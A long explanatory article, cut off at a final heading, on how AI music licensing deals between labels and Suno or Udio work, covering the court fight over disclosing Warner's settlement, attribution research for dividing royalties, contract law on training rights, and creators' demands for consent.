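AI income is unlikely to be a large part of Warner's business yet. Warner's revenue for the year was $7.437 billion, including about $1.56 billion from Spotify, according to *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* (Boles, 2026). Even if Suno had paid Warner its entire $300 million, that would have been about 4% of Warner's revenue. The money could still matter to musicians.

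### What have the labels promised to share?

After v6 came out in September 2026, Kyncl made Warner's most specific promise in a note to staff, which Axios obtained. He wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. He called this a "creation-based revenue stream", because the money comes from people making music rather than listening to it, and expected it to grow as Spotify, Udio and others launched their own services.

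Axios's report on the note includes no percentage, formula or payment date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Suno pays Warner 10% of $300 million in subscription revenue, or $30 million a year. Kyncl would keep his promise whether Warner passed on half of that, giving artists and songwriters $15 million between them, or a tenth, giving them $3 million.

The promise also doesn't specify who would be paid. Warner might pay everyone whose recordings it licensed for training, or only artists who later let fans use their songs and voices. Session musicians aren't mentioned. Warner could also keep an artist's share to recoup advances and other costs. Since Kyncl was writing about subscriptions, his promise may not cover whatever Suno and Udio paid Warner to settle the lawsuits.

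Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025) reported that Universal's artists would receive compensation from both the legal settlement and the new licences. But musicians still don't know what fraction of the settlement money Universal will share, how it will choose the recipients, or whether artists with unrecouped advances will get cash.

Universal and Warner each kept about 58% of the money from an earlier settlement. Universal received €45 million from a confidential legal matter, of which €26 million remained as adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and certain other costs. The other €19 million went on costs, probably mostly payments to artists. Warner kept $7 million of its $12 million digital settlement.

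Universal's recordings business kept €27 million of the €32 million it received from legal settlements in 2024, while its publishing business kept only €2 million of €8 million. Some of that money came from Universal's exit from a joint venture in which artists may have had no stake, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, songwriters have good reason to ask which business will receive the AI money.

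### Suno's fight to withhold the Warner agreement

In their lawsuit against Suno, Universal and Sony have tried to obtain its contract with Warner. They had agreed to give Suno all their signed licences for AI training, so they asked for Suno's in return. Suno refused. Because Warner had left the case, Universal and Sony could get the contract from Warner only by subpoena.

Suno relied on Federal Rule of Evidence 408, which prevents a party at trial from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. Without the rule, a company that paid to end one lawsuit would give the next plaintiff evidence to use against it, so companies would be less willing to settle.

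Paul Levenson, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, sided with Suno on 6 April 2026. Levenson (2026) wrote in *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* that Rule 408 was "not an absolute bar", but he refused to order disclosure because he considered the agreement's relevance "marginal" and thought disclosure might discourage other settlements. He also agreed with Suno that a deal made to end a lawsuit is a poor guide to the market price of a licence.

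Universal and Sony appealed to the district judge, F. Dennis Saylor, two weeks later. They argued that Levenson had treated the contract only as a settlement, when it was also a licence for future training. Suno's announcement had called it "a new partnership" and hadn't mentioned the settlement. The labels also argued that Rule 408 limits what a jury may hear but doesn't stop one side from seeing a document beforehand.

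Universal and Sony also wanted to see Warner's deal with Suno because Suno defends its earlier copying partly by arguing that there was no workable market for licensing enough recordings. The two labels answered that Suno had just bought such a licence. They asked Saylor to order Suno to produce it or, failing that, to stop Suno from arguing that the market doesn't exist. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno* suggested that they may also have wanted to find out why Warner had accepted a partner that refuses the restrictions Universal wants.

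Suno replied on 4 May. Its lawyers called the contract "highly sensitive" in *Defendant's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File a Response to Plaintiffs' Objection* (2026), and accused the labels of asking Saylor to redo a decision that he should overturn only for a clear error. The lawyers warned in their main brief that disclosure would give Universal and Sony "a strategic blueprint for Suno's settlement posture", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. Suno also pointed out that both sides had won and lost evidence disputes during the case, as Music In Africa's *Suno opposes disclosure of Warner Music deal in AI copyright case* reports.

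I find the labels more persuasive about the licence than about Rule 408. Levenson had already said that the rule wasn't an absolute bar, so the labels are partly arguing against a position he didn't take. But Suno now runs its main product under the Warner licence, so the licence is more informative about the market than a one-off payment to end a case would be. Suno was still opposing the labels' objection in May 2026, and Levenson's refusal is the latest known decision.

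### Who benefits from confidentiality?

Suno has a reason to hide its terms with Warner from Universal and Sony, which are suing it over the same conduct that Warner sued over and would probably treat Warner's price as the minimum for their own settlement. Suno has also asked the court to seal the number of audio files that the labels say it used for training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files used to train model* (2026) quotes Suno's argument that publishing the number "would risk significant competitive harm".

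The labels also want secrecy. When Suno asked for records of Universal's and Sony's unfinished negotiations with other AI companies, the two labels objected that the records were commercially sensitive, and Levenson agreed to keep them private. Warner is still negotiating with other AI companies, and Kyncl told shareholders that the Suno deal set "an important precedent" for those talks. If Warner accepted a low price from Suno, publishing that price would weaken Warner's position with the next company.

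Musicians want to know the terms of the deals. The AFM says that nobody has offered its members "compensation or credit" for the use of their recordings in AI training, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. The union also claims a contractual right to know which recordings the labels have licensed. A featured artist or songwriter whom Warner does pay can't check a royalty statement showing, say, $40 from Suno without knowing what Suno paid Warner and how Warner divided it.

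Even if Universal and Sony had won the dispute over the Warner contract, musicians would not have been able to read it. The two labels told the court that Suno could mark it for outside lawyers only, which would also have kept it from the labels' own executives. Suno's outside lawyers already have access on similar terms to the training licences that Universal and Sony have handed over, presumably including Universal's deal with Udio, so they may know more about what Udio pays for Universal's recordings than the musicians who played on them.

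The lawyers-only arrangement suggests a way to check the labels' accounting on musicians' behalf. An independent auditor bound to secrecy could compare what Suno paid Warner with what Warner credited to its artists and songwriters. The auditor could then tell the musicians whether Warner had followed its own formula, without revealing the price to Universal, Sony or another AI company.

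## How could AI licensing money be divided among musicians?

Money that Suno or Udio pays for music is divided twice before it reaches a musician. First, the AI company and the music companies agree on how much each catalogue earns. Then each label or publisher uses its own contracts to work out what it owes individual artists, songwriters and players. The people who made a recording may receive nothing at this second stage, even if the recording earned a lot at the first.

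None of the companies has published a formula for either division. Believe has said that artists who consent to its Suno licence "will be compensated for their music", according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*, but it hasn't said how. Researchers and collecting societies have said more about how the money could be shared.

### Four ways to divide the pool

The simplest rule is to pay the same amount for every track in the training data. The AI company needs only an accurate list of tracks, and an auditor can easily check the sums. The rule makes sense if the money is a payment for copying, since the company has to copy an obscure album track just as it does a number-one single. But a catalogue owner could collect more by cutting recordings into shorter tracks or adding AI-generated ones.

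Labels already have the data to divide the money by streaming share. An artist with 2% of the streams among the licensed recordings would bring in 2% of the AI money. But streams measure what people listen to, which may have little to do with what a model learned. A collection of cleanly recorded drum performances might be very useful in training but have almost no listeners. Dividing it this way would also send most of the money to the artists who already earn the most from streaming.

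A third rule pays when a user selects a particular artist or song, as users will have to do on Udio's Starstruck. It could work like the "user-centric" streaming royalties described in *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), where each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists that subscriber plays. If a fan spent a month remixing only one singer, all the music money from that month's fee would go to that singer's recordings and songs.

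A service can easily log what a user selects, but paying for the selection makes sense only if it affects the result. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MixAudio, a generator made by Neutune, where most of the researchers work. MixAudio takes audio instead of a text prompt. A short recording sets the sound of each instrument, and a mix of the song's other parts sets the harmony. Replacing the short recording changed the sound to match the new one but left the harmony much the same, while replacing the mix changed the harmony but not the sound. Neutune therefore credits the short recording to the recording's owner and the mix to the composition. This fits music's two copyrights, but it is the company's own design and not a legal rule. The test didn't include generated vocals.

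Musicians nobody selects would earn nothing under this rule. Someone who asks Suno for a slow soul ballad hasn't chosen an artist, and Suno blocks requests for a song in a known artist's likeness. Few fans would choose a session bassist by name. To pay these musicians for each song, a company would have to use attribution to estimate how much their recordings influenced that song.

### How attribution works

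Attribution starts from the question of how much less likely the model would have been to generate a given song if the AI company had left one recording out of the training data.

A model of this kind assigns a probability to any piece of music, and researchers use its logarithm because the probabilities are tiny. Deng and colleagues define a track's influence on a generated song as:

*influence = log-probability of the song under the full model − log-probability of the song under a model trained without the track*

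As a hypothetical example, if the first value is −1,000 and the second is −1,003, the track's influence is 3. A negative influence means training on the track made the song less likely.

Measuring each track's influence on a generated song directly would require training a new model for every track, which is impractical with millions of recordings. Researchers instead estimate it from the finished model. For each training track and for the generated song, a program calculates a gradient, which describes how training on that recording would change the model's parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the track probably made the song more likely, so the track gets a high score. More careful methods also correct for how sensitive the model is to parameter changes in each direction.

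Similarity search is an alternative that needs less computing power. Software converts each recording into a list of numbers that describes its sound, then finds the training tracks closest to the generated song. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters, so a label or union with a copy of the training recordings could do it. But a close match doesn't prove influence, because two drummers can sound alike even if the company trained its model on only one of them.

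### Is attribution accurate enough to pay people?

Deng and colleagues tested methods for estimating how much training songs influence a model's output. In their larger experiment, they used a model trained on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs and had it generate 500 pieces. They then removed random groups of songs from the training data, retrained the model, and compared the real effects with the estimates. The better of two attribution methods reached a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Three kinds of similarity search scored between 0.01 and 0.07.

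Similarity did match influence for the few most influential songs, so it may help catch near-copies. It missed other songs that sounded unlike the output but had helped the model produce it. When the researchers removed a group of these songs and retrained the model, it became significantly less likely to generate the same music. A royalty based on similarity would pay nothing to the writers of those songs.

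The experiment used written notes rather than audio, so it provides little evidence about whether a company could trace a drummer's sound. Even if a company could measure each song's influence perfectly, it would still have to decide how to convert influence into payments. In the same study, paying only the most influential song for each output gave the top 1% of songs about 60% of the royalties, while splitting each payment equally among the 500 most influential songs gave them 2.6%.

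Attribution is harder for audio. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) further trained Stable Audio Open, a publicly available generator, on the catalogues of 22 artists. They repeated this 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, and used 200 generated outputs to measure each catalogue's real effect. They then tested two attribution methods against those measurements. The methods did about equally well at ranking, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. For several artists, one method's score was positive and the other's was negative. An artist's pay could therefore depend heavily on which method the company chose.

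Zhang and colleagues also worked out how much of an artist's pay should depend on such a score. Their formula is:

*royalty rate = informativeness of the score ÷ the artist's aversion to risk*

The informativeness of an attribution score normally ranges from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). For the median artist in the study, it was about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, which the researchers treat as typical, that artist would get about 2.4% of the revenue attributed to their catalogue and the rest of their pay as a fixed fee. Perfect attribution would raise the royalty to 50%. At most one of the 22 catalogues had a score precise enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. Closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

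These results favour fixed fees for now, but a fixed fee wouldn't grow if Suno's revenue doubled. The same analysis shows that a company interested only in its own profit would prefer a fixed fee even if attribution were perfect, because artists want extra pay for accepting an uncertain royalty. Better attribution technology alone may therefore not persuade AI companies to offer royalties. The experiment was tiny compared with commercial training, and it added the artists' catalogues to a model already trained on other music.

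Some recordings also seem to influence almost everything a model produces. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four existing generators further on 30,000 ten-second clips and scored each clip against 480 outputs. Part of each clip's score was the same for every output, and this part accounted for between 1% and 65% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and method. In an extreme case from Han, Panahi and Tatar's *ARIA* (2026), one method applied to one part of a model ranked the training tracks almost identically for all 7,148 test cases.

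A royalty calculated directly from such scores would go to the same recordings whether the output was a reggae song or a string quartet. That might still be fair, because the shared part of the scores partly reflects real influence. When Han, Liu and colleagues removed the 3,000 clips with the highest shared scores and retrained the model, it became less likely to produce the outputs as a whole. They suggest that this broad influence supports a general payment for training more than a royalty on a particular song. A licence could combine a flat payment for training with a smaller royalty for specific influence.

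Similarity search has trouble identifying the recordings a model was trained on, even in tests where researchers know the answer. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) produced 648 specially trained models, each from one to six known clips, and hid those clips among 228,000 others. The best of four search programs ranked about 40% of the true sources in its top ten. The average success rate fell from 31% to 21% when Yu and Liu doubled the number of training clips from three to six, far fewer than the millions of recordings Suno used.

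### Sureel and Warner

The start-up Sureel already sells attribution. It breaks each work into component parts to create what it calls "AI DNA", then traces how AI models use those parts. On 10 June, five days after the AFM sued it, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Youbeat's *The Labels Struck the AI Deals* reports that Sureel will continue to serve other companies.

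Warner's purchase seems odd given its partnership with Udio, whose chief executive had said in April that tracing a song to its training data might never be possible with current models. One possible explanation is that, according to a patent, Sureel's method has to be part of a model's training from the start. It may not help with models trained without it, and there is no public sign that Suno used it for v6. The method is proprietary, and none of the studies above tested it.

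Warner would also own the tool that calculates its own share. Zhang and colleagues show that rights holders who can alter their own scores gain by making them look steadier than they are, even if the average score doesn't change. They recommend independent oversight, such as an outside auditor or a collecting society. Warner could reassure other labels and musicians by letting someone else run or check the calculation.

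Session musicians have a further problem because attribution identifies a recording, or perhaps its drum part, but not the drummer. Youbeat adds that even players who are identified may not get paid.

### What have collecting societies published?

Collecting societies license music on behalf of many songwriters and publishers, often on standard terms. The Swedish society STIM launched a collective AI licence in September 2025. Any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply, according to Music Business Worldwide. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. According to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, the Sureel system will trace each output to the works that influenced it and make revenue "auditable in real time". These claims need independent testing, given the research on attribution.

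STIM's licence combines two of the four rules. AI companies pay licensing fees and a share of their revenue, CDO Magazine reports. Rights holders divide the fees partly by how many of their works each company uses, which is close to equal payment per track. They also receive a share of revenue from the model and the music it generates, and influence estimates help to identify whom to pay. Using the generated music in television, radio, advertising or films requires a separate licence.

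According to RouteNote, STIM's licence began as a small pilot and covers only works whose creators have agreed to take part. STIM has not specified the revenue shares, so songwriters can't calculate their likely payments. But they know how the licence works before they decide whether to join, while Warner's songwriters know less about the Suno deal.

GEMA, the German society, has proposed a more specific model. In GEMA's *Two components*, songwriters and publishers earn from the AI service itself and again from later uses of the music it generates. For the first component, GEMA has asked for 30% of the service's net income. The average Suno subscriber pays about $150 a year, so GEMA's rate would take at most about $45 of that for compositions alone. AI companies may negotiate a lower rate or refuse to pay. Neither society's licence covers recordings, so session musicians would get nothing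 from either for their playing.

### From the label to the musicians

A featured artist's contract determines how much of the label's share the artist receives. Royalties of around 20% are common, and many older contracts pay less, but contracts often set a separate rate for licensing income, commonly half of what the label receives. An artist could therefore earn more than twice as much from the same AI payment if it counts as licensing income.

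Labels and artists have fought before over whether recordings were licensed or sold. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that a Universal label had licensed Eminem's recordings to download services such as iTunes instead of selling them as records. The label therefore owed the production company that had signed Eminem early on half of those receipts, rather than the much lower rate for sales. The ruling depended on the wording of one contract, and labels have since rewritten many of their contracts, so artists with different terms could get different shares of the same Suno payment.

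A label can then put an artist's AI royalties towards an unpaid advance, a process called recoupment, so the artist may receive no cash. In 2021 and 2022, Universal, Sony and Warner began to disregard the unpaid balances of many artists who had signed before 2000. Artists who signed later generally still have to recoup.

Songwriters usually do better in this second division. Many modern publishing contracts give the writer 75% or more of what the publisher collects, although writers can also have advances to repay. Session musicians normally get no royalties, so they are paid only if a union agreement or a law requires it, or if the label chooses to pay them.

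### What happened to the Spotify money?

Royalty contracts are usually unclear about how to divide money that isn't tied to a particular recording, such as a lump sum for past copying or a profit on shares in an AI company. The major labels had to decide what to do with a similar windfall in 2018, after Spotify listed on the New York Stock Exchange. They had acquired shares in Spotify years earlier, when it needed their music.

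Sony sold part of its stake and paid artists their share in cash, even if they still owed the label money. Warner sold its whole stake for about $504 million and credited about $126 million, or a quarter, to artists' accounts. Warner artists who still owed the label money had their debt reduced and might not have received any cash. Universal kept its shares. Taylor Swift signed with Universal that November on the condition that it share the proceeds of any future sale with its artists, regardless of what they owed.

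Although each label had promised to share the money, the cash an artist received still depended on which label had signed them. If Warner shares its Suno revenue the way it shared its Spotify money, some of it will go towards paying off artists' old advances. Payments through artists' royalty accounts would also not reach session musicians.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has $120,000 to pay for three songs, $90,000 for the recordings and $30,000 for the compositions. A hit has 80% of the three songs' streams, a ballad has 15%, and an old album track has 5%. The company could divide the money equally among the songs or in proportion to their streams.

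| Song | Label, equal payment | Publisher, equal payment | Label, by streams | Publisher, by streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | $30,000 | $10,000 | $72,000 | $24,000 |
| Ballad | $30,000 | $10,000 | $13,500 | $4,500 |
| Album track | $30,000 | $10,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 |

Three people worked on the album track. The featured artist has a 20% royalty and still owes the label $50,000. The songwriter wrote the song alone, gets 75% of the publisher's receipts and has no debt. The guitarist received a fee on the day of the session and gets no royalty.

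| Person | Equal payment | By streams |
|---|---|---|
| Featured artist | No cash; debt falls by $6,000 | No cash; debt falls by $900 |
| Songwriter | $7,500 | $1,125 |
| Session guitarist | Nothing | Nothing |

The songwriter earns almost seven times as much under equal payment as under payment by streams. The artist and the guitarist get no cash under either rule, so they have more to gain from changing the second division. If the label ignored the artist's debt, as Sony did with its Spotify money, the artist would receive $6,000 under equal payment or $900 by streams. If the contract also treated the AI money as licensing income and gave the artist half, these amounts would rise to $15,000 and $2,250.

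The guitarist would still get nothing, because a better royalty rate doesn't help someone who isn't paid royalties. One possible model is the 5% of satellite and internet radio royalties that US law reserves for session musicians and backing singers, with half going to each group. If the same rule applied here and the guitarist were the only session player on the track, they would get $750 under equal payment or $112.50 under payment by streams.

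## Can artists and songwriters refuse, and what do their groups demand?

Universal and Warner have both promised an "opt-in", meaning that certain uses go ahead only if the artist or songwriter agrees first. The promises clearly cover imitations of a singer's voice but are much vaguer about training AI models. A lawyer who works on record deals says some labels believe they can license recordings for training without asking the artists.

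One AI licence can involve several permissions. Venable (2026), a law firm, separates permission to train a model on music from permission to do something with its output, such as download or sell it. There is also the question of whether users can request a particular artist or a soundalike. For "Respect", an AI company would want Aretha Franklin's 1967 recording for training. A fan's new version would use Otis Redding's composition, and also Franklin's voice if she appeared to sing it. Franklin's heirs might welcome an official remix and still object to training, which also helps the model generate soul records unrelated to Franklin.

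### What does opt-in cover?

Two weeks before Universal settled with Udio, its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff that the company "will NOT license any model that uses an artist's voice", or one that generates new songs incorporating an artist's existing songs, without consent. Universal was then working with nearly a dozen companies on AI products, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy*.

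Read literally, this could cover training, since a model trained on Franklin's recordings has used Franklin's voice. But Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) took it to mean only voice clones and adaptations, and noted that Universal's lawyers would have been sure they needed consent for those anyway. Grainge's later remarks fit the narrower reading. According to Wieduwilt's *Lucian Grainge draws UMG's AI line* (2026), Grainge said of Universal's Spotify deal in May 2026, "Name and likeness, voice are all opt in."

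Reports about Universal's deal with Udio conflict. Planet Money says Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. However, Complete Music Update's *North American songwriter groups join call for transparency and creator consent* reported soon after the settlement that the major labels had refused to confirm they would seek creators' consent for general training, including for Udio's new model. In June 2026, Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* said the labels were still not seeking that consent. Complete Music Update is probably more reliable on this point, because it distinguishes training from other uses and Planet Money quotes no promise from Universal about training.

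The AI Musicpreneur, a news site, reports that artists who join the Udio service will get paid both for training and for what subscribers create. But an artist who declined might lose the payment without getting their recordings out of the model.

Warner's promises are worded more clearly, but they cover only what appears in a new song, not what a company used to train the model. On the day of the Udio settlement, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, listed three principles that Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely* describes as "non-negotiable". In the version Blunt Magazine reproduces, one principle was that new AI-generated songs would use an artist's or songwriter's "name, image, likeness, or voice" only if that person opted in. Six days later, Warner Music Group added compositions to the items requiring opt-in under its Suno deal.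 Neither list includes recordings.

MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control* seems to go further than these announcements. It concluded that artists would apparently have to opt in to Suno's new system and would keep full control of their music.

| Agreement | What artists or songwriters can refuse | Can they refuse training? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Imitation of their voice; new songs that incorporate their existing ones | Reports conflict |
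| Warner and Udio | Use of their voice or compositions in new songs | No public promise |
| Warner and Suno | Use of their name, image, likeness, voice or compositions in new songs | No public promise |
| BMG and Suno | Taking part, though the public terms don't define this | Unclear |
| Believe and Suno | Taking part in new products | Probably, but not confirmed |

BMG's licence with Suno covers recordings and publishing, and settles Suno's past use of BMG's catalogue, according to Interspace Music's *BMG and Suno Strike Global AI Music Partnership*. "Participating" artists and songwriters keep control of their rights and receive compensation. It isn't clear whether the work of those who don't participate stays out of the training data.

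Interspace Music's *Every AI Music Licensing Deal in 2026 Is Opt-In* (2026) points out that even with a real opt-in, the rights holder makes the choice, and that may not be the artist. When Merlin offers its members a licence with Udio, for example, a member label could accept it for its whole catalogue, and whether the label asks its artists depends on their contracts. Companies can refuse. Within days of BMG's deal, the music company Round Hill sued Suno over training, as Making Scene's *AI Licensing Is Becoming a Contract Business* reports.

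The labels ask about voices partly because copyright doesn't cover them. Complete Music Update's *Music and AI 2025's developments that will shape 2026's disputes* explains that an AI company needs a singer's recordings to imitate the singer, but the voice itself falls under personality or publicity rights, where those exist. Tennessee strengthened these rights in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, while the UK has no such right. So owning the master doesn't normally let a label license an imitation of Franklin.

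Some record contracts give labels rights in an artist's voice. A label source told Billboard that the company had been getting exclusive name, image, likeness and voice rights in some territories for years, but said it would not, in practice, license a voice model on its own authority. Billboard's *As AI grows artists labels consider who owns a voice* also quotes a manager who thought labels might object if artists made voice deals without them. So the artist and the label may each need the other's permission to license the artist's voice.

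### Does an old contract allow training?

Most recording contracts signed before about 2020 don't mention AI, but the labels argue that they don't need to. A contract that transfers ownership of the master normally gives the label the right to copy the recording and to let others copy it, and training an AI model on a recording requires copying it. Many contracts also permit "blanket" licences for a whole catalogue or apply to technologies that didn't exist when the artist signed.

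Leading talent lawyers said labels could feasibly rely on this language, according to an April 2026 Billboard investigation relayed in AXS TV's *31 Music Groups Warn Labels and Publishers to Stop Misusing Artist Rights*. One of them, Jason Boyarski, said some labels had already decided they "technically don't need special approvals to train".

Artists can answer that nobody agrees to a use that neither side could have imagined. A singer who signed in 1975 expected the label to sell their records, perhaps in new formats. Training AI on those records helps a company make other records that compete with the singer's. The labels emphasized that competition when they sued Suno in 2024.

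No court appears to have decided whether an old music contract permits AI training, but American courts have heard similar arguments about earlier technologies. The most relevant case for recordings is probably *Greenfield v. Philles Records*, which New York's highest court decided in 2002. The Ronettes, the group behind "Be My Baby", had signed with Phil Spector's label in 1963. They argued that the label couldn't license their recordings to film and television because the contract didn't mention it. The court ruled that it could, because the singers had transferred ownership of the masters without reserving any rights. The label owed them no share of the licensing income, because the contract provided royalties only on record sales.

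Creators have done better when they granted a limited licence and kept the copyright. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a licence to televise a film containing a song didn't cover videocassettes, which were barely known when the parties signed. In 2002, another appeals court refused to stop an e-book publisher from selling novels whose authors had granted Random House the right to publish them "in book form".

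The wording can also help the company. Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for *Fantasia* in 1939, with permission to record it "in any manner, medium or form". In 1998, a federal appeals court ruled in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* that this licence extended to video. The judges said that if a licence's words reasonably cover a new use, someone who wants to exclude that use should have to negotiate an exception.

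These cases favour the labels on American recordings, because a standard record contract is more like the Ronettes' transfer than a film licence. An artist would have a much better chance with a contract that reserves unnamed uses to the artist or requires the artist's approval for licences like those with Suno and Udio. Artists could also invoke the duty of good faith that New York law implies in every contract, but courts seldom let it override a right that the contract clearly grants.

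Songwriters are in a somewhat stronger position. Most publishing contracts require the writer's approval for an adaptation, such as a reggae version of "Respect" with new words. A publisher could argue that training a model on a song doesn't adapt it, since the model doesn't normally contain a new version of any particular song. A songwriter could reply that the right to publish and license a song never included the right to use it to help build a machine that writes other songs. US courts haven't resolved this question.

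Even if a label can license music without the artist's permission, it may still have to pay the artist. Many contracts give the artist half of licensing income, but others, like the Ronettes', don't mention it. Artists who can't stop a licence still have good reason to check their contracts.

### What new contracts say about training

Some labels now ask for training rights explicitly. In March 2026, the manager Jimmy Hession was negotiating a contract for the producer Paul Harris with B1 Recordings, a German dance label that Sony owns. The draft gave B1 "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use the recording in generative AI, including for training.

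Hession won Harris the right to approve such uses. But Wieduwilt (2026), in *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts*, notes an exception for any "blanket license" that gives an AI company access to "all or a significant portion" of Sony's catalogue. Universal and Warner have been signing catalogue licences. If Sony signed one too, Harris could veto smaller deals but would have no say in the most important one.

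Other companies ask for similar rights. An October 2025 distribution contract from Believe permits it to license music for AI training, although Believe says the artist agreed under an opt-in system. BMG's German distribution contract includes an "AI Right" to use the artist's catalogue as training data. According to Music AI Partners' *AI Clauses Are the New 360 Deals* (2026), the contract also lets BMG make AI-based adaptations but forbids the artist to deliver tracks made with AI. Companies can truthfully say that artists consented to such terms, but an artist may have accepted them along with dozens of others, months before there was a specific AI deal to consider.

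Labels' use of new clauses to cover AI training doesn't necessarily mean that their older contracts left it out. The clauses come mostly from Germany and France, where the law expects a contract to specify the rights it transfers. German courts generally interpret a vague grant no more widely than the contract's purpose requires. Colin Morrissey, an artists' lawyer, told Billboard that explicit training grants remain rare in American major-label deals. American labels may omit them because they think the older, broader wording is enough.

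European performers may have more power to refuse than Americans. Adami, a French society that collects money for performers, says it has opted out on behalf of thousands of members, and that labels and AI companies can't ignore this. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Le Hot, makes that case in a statement from AEPO-ARTIS, the association of European performers' organisations.

### When several people made the song

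Refusing is simple only for someone who wrote, performed and recorded a song alone and owns all of it. The day after the Udio settlement, the Music Artists Coalition (MAC), an American group founded by the veteran manager Irving Azoff, asked what would happen if the writers or performers on one track disagreed about using it to train AI. Music Business Worldwide reported the question in *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*, and no one has publicly answered it yet.

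Suppose five people wrote a song, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing to an AI licence, independently of the others. If the AI company needs all five to agree, its chance of getting the song is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If it needs only one, the chance is above 99.9%. Requiring unanimous agreement lets one writer block income that the other four want, while requiring only one agreement makes a single refusal practically meaningless.

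Under US law, any co-owner of a song can grant a non-exclusive licence without the others' permission, unless they have agreed otherwise, but must share the proceeds with them. UK law requires every co-owner's permission. In practice, publishers usually license only the shares they control, so a careful AI company would get a licence for each share.

Recordings involve more people whose permission may be needed. Making Scene's *AI Training Royalties Are Coming* lists questions a musician might have to answer before licensing one track, including whether a producer owns part of the master, whether a guest singer signed a release and whether anyone cleared the samples. A label usually collects the paperwork on these points when it makes the record, which is one reason AI companies prefer to deal with labels.

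It also means hired players have usually signed away any power to refuse. Roger Hawkins drummed on "Respect", but the label didn't need his agreement to release the record, and drumming isn't a name, likeness or voice. Warner could keep every opt-in promise to the heirs of Franklin and Redding without contacting Hawkins's heirs. Backing singers are a harder case because a model could imitate their voices. Neither Warner nor Universal has said whether "artists" includes them. The AFM argues that its union agreement gives session musicians separate rights when a label puts their recordings to a new use.

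If a drummer objected to AI training, a producer could hire another for a future recording but could not easily remove the drummer from a finished one. If the drummer had a veto, the singer and the songwriters would lose the licence too. Groups that want consent from every contributor rarely explain how they would settle such a disagreement. One possible rule would let featured artists and songwriters decide whether to allow training, and guarantee session players a payment whenever it is allowed.

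### The open letter of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to the world's labels and publishers. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated it. Most reports give the number of signatories as 31, although Music Week (2026) gives it as 29. They include MAC, the Artists Rights Alliance, the Black Music Action Coalition and Songwriters of North America from the US, and the Ivors Academy and Featured Artists Coalition from the UK. The published list doesn't include the 100 Percenters or any musicians' union.

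The signatories said major labels and publishers were writing to artists and songwriters, telling them they would be opted in to AI uses by default. They would then have to object to get out, if they can object at all, whereas the opt-in Warner promises for voices excludes anyone who doesn't respond. According to Music Week, the groups also complained that companies asking for consent often ask only about voice and not about using the music itself to build AI.

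Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* reproduces the letter, which has three principles:

- **Consent:** Artists and songwriters must agree to each specific use. Companies can't make agreement a condition of a new contract, bury it in general wording, obtain it forever or punish anyone for refusing.
- **Compensation:** Creators must share in the money, and companies must say what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company.
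- **Transparency:** Creators must learn which rights a deal covers, what it permits, how long it lasts and how they can withdraw.

Withdrawing consent would be difficult in practice because an AI company can't simply delete one artist's contribution from a finished model. The company could immediately block requests that name the artist and leave the recordings out of its next model, but removing their influence from the current one would generally mean retraining it. Getting consent in advance is therefore more important for training than for remixes.

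The groups also wrote that artists and songwriters remain the main holders of many of the rights involved, including image rights, moral rights and performers' "neighbouring" rights. This argument is stronger in Europe, where performers have their own rights in their recorded performances. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the UK's Music Managers Forum, told the labels, "These rights are not yours to sell". She is right about most singers' voices, but probably not about an American master recording that the artist transferred to the label.

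The labels' trade body, the IFPI, replied that its members had sued infringers, lobbied for legislation and developed licences that return revenue to artists and songwriters. It acknowledged that members had taken "different approaches" but did not commit to asking artists and songwriters before their music is used to train AI. Complete Music Update complained that the IFPI had answered a question about how labels treat artists by talking about how AI companies treat labels. Music Week ran the IFPI's reply alongside earlier statements from Universal and Warner, neither of which addressed default opt-ins. Universal said it was striking "responsible" licences so that artists and songwriters get paid, and Warner said it was setting guardrails "on behalf of artists everywhere".

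The labels have a practical case for their approach, though they haven't made it very openly. Developers want many recordings quickly. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*, they are likely to prefer blanket access, while artists ask for detailed, continuing control. If clearing a catalogue took years, an AI company might decide to train without a licence and argue fair use. That would justify simple procedures, such as one letter with a clear deadline and a working way to refuse, but it doesn't explain why artists shouldn't have the choice.

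### What do American songwriters and artists want?

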